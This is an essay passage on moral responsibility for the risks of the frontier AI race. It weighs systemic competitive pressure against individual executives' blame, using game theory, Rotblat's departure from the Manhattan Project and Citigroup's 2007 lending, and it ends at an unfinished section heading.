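# Individual Leaders or the Competitive System: Who Is Responsible for the Risks of the AI Race

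## The two positions, and what it means to be responsible in a race

The AI race is the contest among a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to build ever more capable general-purpose AI systems. They are called frontier AI companies because they train the most capable models. Each company gains by moving faster than its rivals, but all of them bear more risk when everyone moves fast. The risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Many AI researchers also see some chance of human extinction.

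People who take the risks of the AI race seriously disagree about who is responsible for them. Some blame the companies' chief executives by name, while others blame the competition between the companies and the lack of rules to restrain it. The dispute mixes the question of who deserves blame with the question of where pressure would reduce the risk, and the answers can differ. A chief executive may deserve blame even if replacing him would change nothing because his successor would carry on as before. A legislator who has done nothing wrong may be the person best placed to reduce the risk.

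### The argument in autumn 2026

Company leaders had been warning of disaster for years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and had left Anthropic before his stock options vested, accused the companies on X of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, asked what it means to warn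 that a technology could be catastrophic while competing to make it more powerful.

Amodei's reading of Coxon shows how the same facts can support either position. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that Coxon was calling out "the dynamic of the industry as a whole" and not Anthropic. Coxon's posts are hard to read that way because, according to Kim, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, which is a charge against two named firms.

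Some powerful people reject the premise. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Zuckerberg added that Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. If that account is right, the delay is an example of a company holding something back alone, though he may not have intended it as one.

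### The systemic view and where it comes from

On the systemic view, competition and a lack of rules produce the risk, so blaming leaders misses the cause. Julie Guirado, executive director of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of digital products, set out this position in Persuasion (2026) some months before the autumn quarrel. She was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. No regulator or independent body had a say when Anthropic chose to build such an advanced model, judged it too dangerous for public release, and picked the partners who would help repair the flaws. Anthropic told policymakers and the public afterwards.

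Guirado blames "a broken incentive structure" more than rogue chief executives, though she grants that blaming them is tempting. In her account, developers are not malevolent; they respond rationally to a system that rewards progress now and leaves the consequences for later. Each reasons that if he does not build the technology, someone else will. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, which holds that a person does no wrong, or less wrong, because someone else would have done the same. Guirado wants independent testing before release, standard public reporting of risks, protection for whistleblowers, and legal responsibility for companies whose products cause foreseeable harm. She writes that carmakers fitted seat belts because they knew they would pay for cutting corners and because insurers and legislators pushed them.

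Her case against blaming individuals is weaker than her case for rules. People can be at fault without meaning harm, as drunk drivers are. She also reports that AI companies have given large sums to political committees that back tech-friendly candidates and work to block state laws. If so, the companies helped create the incentive structure she describes, and particular people inside them approved the spending.

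The idea is older. Many people who worry about AI know it from Scott Alexander's long blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god whom Allen Ginsberg made the spirit of industrial civilisation in a famous poem, and Alexander uses the name for what he calls multipolar traps. In such a trap, competitors can sacrifice something they value to gain an edge. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, while those who refuse fail. In the end, everyone stands about where they started relative to one another, but the thing they valued is gone.

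In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm in the lake $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out the profit. If every farmer runs a filter that costs $300 a month, the pollution stops and each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and switch off their filters one by one, until the profits vanish again, though no farmer wanted that.

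Alexander accepts that some capitalists are greedy, but argues that others face such intense competition that less scrupulous rivals would replace anyone who behaved better. He writes of these capitalists' business practices that "no one else has any choice in the matter". One reader agreed, commenting on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one".

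That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that even a drop to 95 per cent would improve the outlook. Alexander himself gives a stronger reason to doubt the conclusion, because he lists coordination among the forces that keep people out of traps and counts social codes as coordination alongside governments. In his terms, students who shun cheats have a rule and a way to enforce it. Public blame of a chief executive could work in the same way. So a person can accept all of Alexander's account of traps and still think that blaming people is one way out.

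On the individual view, particular leaders are to blame for AI risk and should answer for it personally. Alex Galbraith argued in Salon in September 2026 that chief executives cannot take credit for the good AI does and disown the harm. Some who share his view want prosecutors to be able to charge executives with crimes.

Many writers hold parts of both positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the unregulated race for market share a recipe for the worst outcomes, which is the systemic diagnosis. He also points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and he wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

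### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. Suppose a tenant's bath overflows and water comes through the ceiling of the flat below. She is causally responsible, because her bath did the damage. She is blameworthy if she deserves moral criticism for what she did, given what she knew and could have done instead. She would be if she had left the tap running and gone out, but not if the tap had come off in her hand and she had run for help. Liability means that the law makes someone pay, or punishes them, with or without moral fault, so the bill might go to a landlord who did nothing wrong. Philosophers also speak of forward-looking responsibility, a duty to help put a problem right, whoever caused it. A neighbour who has the key to the stopcock has this duty, and he ought to turn the water off even though he caused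 nothing and did nothing wrong.

Guirado and Galbraith contradict each other less than they seem to once we separate these senses of responsibility. Guirado plays down the blameworthiness of leaders, but she wants companies to be held liable and says that the public and its institutions have a responsibility to govern AI. Galbraith compares an AI developer to someone who releases a cable car at the top of a San Francisco hill. If it smashed into a lobby, he writes, people would go up the hill to look for the man who threw the switch. Finding him would answer the causal question, but to judge whether he was blameworthy, they would still have to ask what he knew and why he did it.

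Even causation is hard to establish in the AI race. Researchers, investors, chip makers, customers and governments all affect how fast the companies move, and perhaps no single contribution is decisive. This is the problem of many hands, which arises when many people contribute to an outcome and it is difficult to find any one of them responsible. But this difficulty does not show that everyone is innocent. If ten people push a parked car over a cliff and eight could have managed it, no single push was necessary, and all ten did wrong.

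### When blame is fair

A person is ordinarily to blame for an act only if they knew, or should have known, what it risked, had control over it, and had a reasonable alternative. Aristotle excused people who act in ignorance or under force. He also discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. The captain knows what he is doing and isn't physically forced to do it, but no sensible person blames him, because he would otherwise lose the ship.

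Knowledge is the easiest condition to establish for the heads of AI companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that they were giving the same warnings before they had companies to run, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He is rebutting the theory that the warnings are a trick to raise share prices, but his argument also means that the leaders can hardly claim to be surprised by the risks. Many researchers shared their fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

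Uncertainty about the danger is also a poor excuse. In Galbraith's example, it would be wrong to release the brakes precisely because nobody can see whether the tracks at the bottom of the hill are clear. The one serious reply is that a leader may have believed a careful company at the front would make the whole race safer, and so took one risk to reduce another. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on the evidence, and the answer may differ from one leader to the next.

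Control comes in degrees. No chief executive controls the industry, but each has a large say over what their own company trains, tests and releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and of the societies that govern it. A chief executive who believes this concedes that they have a good deal of control over those risks.

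Most of the argument is about the remaining condition, a reasonable alternative. Leaders who plead competitive pressure claim that they could not have held back without being overtaken or removed, which would put them in the position of Aristotle's captain. The comparison holds only if the storm was real and the ship would otherwise have sunk. It is weaker if the captain sailed into the storm for a prize, or if the cargo belonged to people who had never agreed to the voyage. Leaders also have options short of stopping entirely, such as pressing for binding rules, seeking an agreement with rivals, or resigning. Umoh uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving an institution) and "voice" (staying to change it), and observes that delay undermines both. The longer people take part in something they later describe as dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled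 dissent from an attempt to absolve themselves.

### A race between two companies

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows what a company loses by holding back. In this example, two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or to go fast without knowing the other's choice. The numbers in the table stand for how good each outcome is for each company overall, with A's number first. The two versions differ only in what a company gets when it goes fast while the other is careful.

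| What the companies do | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A fast, B careful | 4, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| A careful, B fast | 1, 4 | 1, 2.5 |
| Both fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the first version, if B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. A does better by 1 by going fast whatever B does, so no amount of trust in B would change A's choice. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, though all would prefer that nobody raced. Alexander's fish farmers are in a version of it with a thousand players.

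Lowering the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 makes mutual restraint stable. If B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and only 2.5 by racing, so once both are careful, neither company has a reason to start racing. Mutual racing is also stable, because if B races, A still gets 2 by racing and only 1 by being careful. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint if it can trust the others to show it too. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

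In the second version, care is the better choice for A only if A thinks the probability that B will be careful is above two thirds. If *p* is that probability, care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and speed is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). If the careful company gets 0 instead of 1 when it comes second, the threshold rises to four fifths. The fear of losing to a reckless rival therefore matters in an assurance game because it raises the level of trust a company needs to choose care.

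### Which game the companies are playing

The lone racer's reward could fall because its own product might harm it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from summer 2026 on the discussion site LessWrong, models this possibility. In the model, both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligent AI. Whoever builds it first gains W if the system does what its makers intend. With probability P it does not, and everyone suffers a loss of size D. A side that builds alone therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − P)W − PD, which is worse than the 0 from joint restraint whenever P is greater than W/(W + D).

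If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the crossover comes at a 50 per cent probability of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad, the crossover is 10 per cent, and at ninety-nine times it is 1 per cent. Above the crossover, the race is an assurance game. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to a rival, so in this model worrying that China will get there first cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The post also notes that Amodei and Musk have each put the probability of disaster at 10 per cent or more. On those estimates, a leader who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a joint halt to racing alone.

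The model is simple, and the post acknowledges some of its limits. The model assumes that the first system settles everything, so a loser's dangerous AI does no harm. The post claims only that an agreement is possible in theory, and verification would be the hard part. A reader raised a different problem in the comments. For a powerful person who hopes that AI will cure ageing, quick success could mean the difference between dying and living more or less for ever. W might then be enormous for him, and he would be in a prisoner's dilemma while the public was in an assurance game.

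Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies where AI is heading, proposed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a machine that could destroy humanity should at least consider ways to stop anyone from building it. In a 2023 essay for TIME, she argued that AI is unlike a classic arms race, in which one party could in theory get ahead and win, because the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Whether it makes sense to go faster also depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect the rest, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

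The race on the ice differs from the fish farms in how much of the harm falls on the person who causes it. The farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and suffers $1 of his own pollution, while the sprinter who breaks the ice falls in with everyone else. How closely AI resembles the race on the ice depends on how likely it is to cause a disaster that would also harm its developers, and people who think that very unlikely will still see a prisoner's dilemma. Grace does not prove them wrong, but she shows that a race is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma.

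Grace later made that point more precisely in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but it isn't in their interest to. People can likewise race to build AI when racing is a bad move even for them, as rival cities might each drag a wooden horse through the gates for fear that the others will get theirs in first. The distinction matters, she argues, because people use the importance of winning to justify imposing great harm on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require that the incentives are those of a race, not just that people are racing.

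In a true prisoner's dilemma, a leader who held back alone would make his company worse off and leave the rival racing, so competitive pressure has some force as an excuse. The table shows that racing leaves him better off, but that alone does not excuse him, just as gaining from theft does not excuse a thief. To excuse the leader, the loss from restraint would have to be so heavy that nobody could reasonably ask him to bear it.

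In an assurance game, a leader can excuse racing only by saying he had good reason to think the others would race. That can be true, but it also matters what he did to find out, and whether he offered terms or backed rules that would have bound everyone. A leader who tells the public that rivals will never slow down also gives those rivals a reason to keep racing.

The payoffs may be part of what a leader is responsible for. Grace remarks that it matters little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. Suppose that being the only one to race is worth 2.5 to a company once it counts the danger, and that money and status raise that to 4 for its leader. He then faces a prisoner's dilemma because of what he personally stands to gain. Few people would accept that gain as an excuse for racing, though it explains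 why he does it.

### The claims that the cases have to test

People who defend the leaders, or who think naming them is beside the point, rely on a few factual claims. One is that the leaders could not have acted otherwise. We can test this by looking at what happened to people who held back, or tried to, and to their organisations. The excuse looks much weaker if some of them suffered only modest losses than if restraint brought ruin every time.

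Another is the replaceability argument, that one leader makes no difference because a successor would do the same. This confuses a prediction with a moral claim. The prediction may be wrong, since a successor may be slower, or less able to raise money and attract staff. Even if it is right, it mainly affects where pressure would help, and the leader can still be responsible, just as a getaway driver is still guilty if the gang had a second driver waiting.

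The last argument is that blaming individuals distracts from reform. The two sides disagree about how politics works. Anger at a famous leader might draw attention away from a dull bill on safety testing that needs it. But that anger might also help the bill get a hearing, and leaders who expect to be held accountable for a disaster may come to support the rules.

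## The atomic bomb project and the scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat was one of the few people to leave a race to build a dangerous technology while it was still under way. In 1944 he left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Rotblat, a physicist born in Warsaw in 1908, had joined the project with other scientists from Britain.

For many of these scientists, the fear of a German bomb justified the project. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had written to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn that an atomic bomb might be possible. In a passage that the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes, Rotblat wrote that using his knowledge to make such a weapon was abhorrent to him. He joined anyway because he thought only an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. "We needed the bomb so that it would not be used,"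 he explained fifty years later in *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, in Times Higher Education. That reasoning justified the work only as long as Germany might build a bomb.

### How Rotblat came to leave

Rotblat arrived at the beginning of 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. In recollections quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he says he saw almost at once that his fear of a German bomb was groundless. Even the Americans, whose industry was intact, needed an enormous effort and were still far from a bomb, and Hitler was losing the war. Rotblat stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut, he explains elsewhere in *Joseph Rotblat*.

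In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) told the story of his departure for the first time. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were allies at the time, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat saw this as a betrayal. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked permission to go home.

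The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented the conversations in it, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. A box holding his research notes and letters disappeared from a train on the way, and he never got it back.

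He then moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, the scientists' movement he had helped to start. Leaving the project brought him suspicion and some losses, but it did not ruin him. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb.

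### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. The most common reason they gave him for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait longer, because they believed the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

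This is one man's testimony, written forty years later. He could not discuss it with anyone after he said he was leaving, so the reasons he gives come from conversations he had before then and long afterward. But he does not flatter himself, since he admits he might behave the same way again in a similar war.

Rotblat's list of reasons does not include the claim that someone else would have done the work anyway. Saving American lives is a real justification, but it differs from the one that had brought these scientists to Los Alamos. In remarks published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat describes how the project's purpose drifted from deterring the use of a bomb to using one to end the war. People can keep working through such a change without ever deciding to accept the new purpose.

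### The replaceability argument, step by step

The project carried on without Rotblat. It is therefore natural to ask whether it mattered morally that he left, and whether those who stayed did anything wrong by staying. The replaceability argument, which would clear them, runs as follows:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
2. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it just as well and just as soon.
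3. So my doing the work makes nothing worse.
4. So I do no wrong by doing it.

Step 1 is a moral claim and step 2 is a prediction, and critics have attacked both.

The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the moral claim in 1973 with the case of George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the work will continue anyway and the job will go to a chemist without scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously. If only consequences count, George should clearly accept, because his family gains and the weapons arrive a little later.

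Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and that even someone who disagreed should not find the matter obvious. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do. On his view, a theory that requires George to set aside his deepest commitments because of what another chemist would do reduces him to a channel for results and destroys his integrity. Critics reply that George is keeping his conscience clear while leaving others to be killed by the zealous chemist's weapons. This reply is strong if George would slow the research by taking the job, but much weaker if the other chemist would do the same work at the same speed, because then George's refusal harms only his family.

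Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, accepted the moral claim and focused on the prediction that someone else would do the work in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He held that an act which really makes no difference is not wrong, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes from Pomona College. The argument therefore succeeds when someone equally able and equally quick is certain to step in and the act has no other bad effects. Glover thought people claim to be in that position far more often than they are.

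One of their mistakes is what he called a size illusion. A donor reasons correctly that her gift will make no significant difference to a famine, then wrongly concludes that it will make no significant difference to anyone, even though it could save a person's life.

People also treat very small harms as no harm at all. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a lunch of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet all the lunches disappear. Each bandit has taken 100 beans in total, so he has done as much harm as if he had eaten one villager's whole lunch. Glover called this the principle of divisibility. An earlier version of the notes, Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), records a student's objection that in cases such as city smog, each person's share is too small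 to make anyone a wrongdoer. That objection hardly applies to people whose share is large, such as the head of a frontier AI company.

Glover also pointed to spirals, in which one act changes what other people do. A party that loses a few votes looks like a loser and then loses more. A resignation can work the same way by showing hesitant colleagues that someone shares their doubts and has acted on them. The intelligence chief's order of silence prevented any such spiral at Los Alamos, because colleagues who had heard only the cover story could not know that one of them had left over the question that troubled them too.

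Relying on the argument in public creates a further problem. If people believed that harmful acts are permissible whenever they make no difference, many would use the belief to excuse acts that did make a difference. Glover considered whether the view should therefore stay "esoteric", known only to a few. A chief executive gives up that safeguard when he uses the argument to defend his company on television.

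### Ten scientists and a project that needs eight

The principle of divisibility works for beans because every bean taken does some harm. Glover recognised that other cases have a sharp threshold. In an election, for example, votes beyond the winning one change nothing.

Suppose ten scientists work on a weapon and, as with the ten people pushing a car over a cliff, eight would be enough. All ten stay, and the weapon kills many people. Each scientist can truthfully say that his own departure would have changed nothing, yet the weapon exists because they all stayed, and the project would have stopped if three had left.

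Derek Parfit gave a simpler case in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the victim's fate any worse, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did wrong. Parfit attributed that conclusion to a mistake in what he called moral mathematics, the assumption that when we judge an act by its effects, "the only relevant effects are the effects of this particular act" (quoted in Petersson 2004, *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*). He argued instead that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself.

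To decide who belongs to the set, Parfit looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group is both of the two shooters, or any three of the ten scientists. Each scientist belongs to 36 of the 120 possible groups of three, so the test applies equally to all ten, and no scientist can be excused on the ground that he was one of the two who weren't needed.

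The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that Parfit's supposed mistake is a truism, since the effects of an act are just the effects of that act. Petersson answers that an act can help to cause a result that would have happened without it. On his account, the act must tend to bring about the harm. A physicist whose calculations went into the weapon helped to cause the deaths, even if a colleague could have done the same calculations. Merely belonging to a group is not enough, so someone who had only been friends with the ten would bear no blame for the weapon.

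Parfit later took back part of his claim. In his unpublished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he still held that the two shooters act wrongly together, but no longer that each acts wrongly as judged by the full facts. He added that wrongness judged by the full facts does not carry blame, which depends on what a person had reason to believe. He illustrated the difference with ten miners trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine either way. Someone who knew where the miners were would never close the third gate, but the rescuers, who do not know, should close it.

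The scientists are in the same position as the rescuers because none of them knows who else will leave. Leaving cannot rescue the project, and it might help stop it. Parfit concluded that each person ought to act if there is even a slight chance that enough others will do the same, provided that nothing is lost by trying.

One scientist's departure is decisive only if exactly two of the other nine also leave. If each of the nine has a 10 per cent chance of leaving, independently of the rest, the probability of exactly two departures is 36 × 0.1² × 0.9⁷, or about 17 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance, it is about 0.3 per cent. But if the weapon would kill 100,000 people, even a 0.3 per cent chance of being decisive would save more than 300 lives on average. A scientist who thought that the bomb would save more lives than it took would reach the opposite conclusion from the same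 calculation. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued against Parfit that probabilistic risk assessment deals better with acts whose effects on large numbers of people seem imperceptible. The approach suits the scientists' case because it measures what each person's choice adds to the risk and does not need the idea of a group that acts wrongly.

It also leaves some of them with a valid excuse. If a scientist is practically certain that nobody else will leave, he would lose his career by leaving and achieve nothing. He may still have a duty to find out what the others think. The colleagues who agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers could have asked whether enough of them felt the same way to make a difference. Wartime secrecy made that difficult, though the subject had come up in Rotblat's earlier conversations.

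It is unclear how far this applies to Los Alamos, because the real project employed far more than ten scientists and nobody knows how many departures would have stopped it. If Rotblat was right that most of his colleagues had no scruples, the project might have continued even after everyone with scruples had left.

### "Someone else would do it" and "someone worse would do it"

George's colleague said that the laboratory would carry on without George, and that whoever replaced him would be more zealous. People who defend their part in a race often combine these two defences, although they contradict each other on whether the person matters. "Someone else would do it" implies that the person's taking part makes no difference, while "someone worse would do it" implies that it makes things better.

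People who defend their work by saying that someone else would do it need evidence that a substitute is willing and able to take the job and would advance the work as fast and as far. This is easier to show for an ordinary chemist than for a rare expert or the founder of a company. Even if the defense succeeds, it only removes an objection to the work and does not give anyone a reason to do it. Rotblat called his participation "pointless" once the German threat had gone. He could leave without believing that he could stop the bomb, because he no longer had a good reason to help build it.

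The defence that someone worse would do it requires much more. The rival must really be trying and have some prospect of success, the rival's success must be worse than one's own, and one's own work must make the rival less likely to succeed or do harm. If the work lowers the probability of the rival's success by *q*, that success would be worse by an amount *L*, and the work itself has an expected harm *H*, the defence holds only if *qL* is greater than *H*. For Rotblat, *L* was enormous, so even a small *q* could justify a great deal. He thought from his first weeks at Los Alamos that *q* was small. When he learned that Germany had given up, *q* fell to zero, and preventing a German bomb could no longer justify the work.

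Groves's remark shows how easily a new enemy can replace the old one. An argument in 1944 that the Soviet Union was now the worse party that might get the bomb would have needed its own evidence about Soviet progress and intentions, and its own estimate of whether an American bomb would prevent a Soviet one or hasten it. Scientists who had agreed to work against Hitler had not thereby agreed to work against the Soviet Union. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* also points out that a weapon design made for a justified war outlasts it, and others can then use it for unjustified harm, so *H* should include that harm from the start.

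The "someone worse" defence also implies opposite behaviour in George's case and Rotblat's. George does good only if he is a less productive weapons researcher than the man he keeps out, so he should work slowly. A scientist in Rotblat's position, racing an enemy, does good only by working fast. A person who joins a dangerous company to be a moderating influence, and then defends its speed by pointing to a rival, has switched from the first version of the defence to the second.

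### Saunders on the race to build AGI

William Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI systems that might become smarter than people. There, he sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thought he might well have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and hoped he would then have resigned as Rotblat did. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he turned these thoughts into eight rules for people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human can.

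Under Saunders's definition, Alice is racing Bob if she does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it helps her win, and because she thinks her victory would be better for the world than his. OpenAI's founders had used this justification, the "someone worse" defence, about Google. Saunders's rules specify what Alice must do before she relies on it. She should write down in advance the conditions under which she would stop, such as a large lead or a change in her opponent, and keep checking how close Bob really is. She must also weigh how bad his victory would be against the dangers of racing, and seriously attempt alternatives such as negotiation.

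The rule about checking comes from the bomb project. Saunders thinks the Allies could perhaps have learned sooner how far Germany was from a bomb, and he warns against racing an imagined rival. In China's case, he wants evidence from people who track data centre construction before anyone uses a Chinese threat to justify haste. He fears an authoritarian state developing dangerous AI, but he is more afraid that both sides will cut corners on safety as they escalate.

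He also draws on the 1940s for his rule against giving power to unaccountable people. Szilard and Einstein had influence when they decided to write to Roosevelt but had lost it by the end. Szilard's 1945 petition asked President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb. It never reached Truman, and Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

At OpenAI, Saunders saw no serious effort to follow his rules about racing, apart from one failed attempt at an alternative. He also criticised a draft safety policy that did not say whether the company would release a system it had rated a critical risk. He and several others objected, and he credits OpenAI with then promising not to release such a system. He resigned after losing trust in the leadership. When he left, the company gave him an agreement under which departing staff could lose vested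 shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised OpenAI. The company backed away from these agreements after they became public. They resemble the order that Rotblat received, since in both cases the organisation tried to prevent those who stayed from learning why a colleague had left.

Saunders prefers rules to case-by-case judgement because he thinks people inside a race are biased and poorly informed. He asks which rules would be good for everyone in a similar position to adopt. Glover's doubt about this kind of reasoning was that the answer depends on how we describe the position. "Build a weapon to stop Hitler" and "build a dangerous technology before a competitor you trust less" can both be described as racing against someone worse, but few people would consider them equally permissible.

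That difference is the weakest point in the comparison between the bomb and AI. Rotblat had one enemy, and a single piece of news removed the threat. AI companies have several competitors, and Saunders accepts that the Western ones are close together, so no such news is likely. Their defence depends much more on *L*, the amount by which a rival's victory would be worse. Hitler's victory would clearly have been far worse than Roosevelt's, but the gap between two Californian companies may be small, and Saunders calls it uncertain and liable to change. On this point the AI companies have a weaker case for racing than the Allies had in 1942, even though their rivals are more obviously real.

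The dangers also differ, because a bomb harms people when someone decides to drop it, while an AI system might do great harm that its makers never intended. The nearest parallel in the bomb project was the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists ruled out beyond reasonable doubt through calculations before the first test. Saunders would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker, and thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending life on Earth would probably have been too high. He doubts that anyone can calculate the risks of AI as precisely.

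AI also has many uses unrelated to beating a rival, such as medical research. Unlike Rotblat, a researcher who stops believing in the race can still think the work is worth doing. Saunders allows for this when he says that a company could leave the race without closing, by working to make its models more reliable instead of more capable.

Rotblat was also one scientist among many, and nobody expected him to shut down the project. He himself remarks that one would not expect Groves to end it as soon as Germany was defeated. His story is good evidence that an employee could leave and still have a career, but it doesn't show what would have happened to a director who tried to stop the project.

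## Citigroup in 2007 and the excuse of competitive pressure

Charles Prince had the authority that Rotblat lacked. He was chief executive of Citigroup, an American bank with about 350,000 employees, from October 2003 to November 2007. In July 2007 he told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and that his bank was still dancing. The remark became the best-known statement of the competitive-pressure excuse. Sixteen months after he made it, the US government was rescuing Citigroup.

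### The lending Prince meant

Prince was talking about loans for company takeovers, a business called leveraged lending. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, and banks compete to lend it to them. By 2007 the terms had become very generous. *All In*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, describes how some borrowers could put off paying interest by taking on more debt and others escaped the usual limits on further borrowing. The banks sold many of these loans to investors, so the business depended on investors continuing to buy. In the same interview, Prince warned that things would be "complicated" when the music stopped, but people who quote him often leave that out.

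Investors stopped buying that summer, and the banks were left holding the loans. In the autumn Citigroup said it expected to write off $1.4 billion on its buyout lending (Calculated Risk, 2007). It also expected to lose $1.3 billion on securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) and $600 million on credit trading.

The mortgage losses soon became far larger. Citigroup had been making collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool mortgage securities and divide the income into layers of varying risk. It had more than $40 billion at stake in the supposedly safest layers. Prince left in November after $11 billion of new write-downs, according to CNNMoney, with a pay package that Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* puts at $38 million. *Citigroup*, Wilmarth's law review study of the bank's failures, counts more than $130 billion of write-downs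 between mid-2007 and the end of 2009. The government put in $45 billion of capital and supplied another $500 billion in guarantees and other help, more than it gave any other bank.

The $1.4 billion loss on buyout loans was about 1 per cent of those write-downs, though more losses on such loans followed. Prince's remark was about buyout lending, which therefore caused only a small part of Citigroup's losses.

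### What he told the Commission, and what he had asked for

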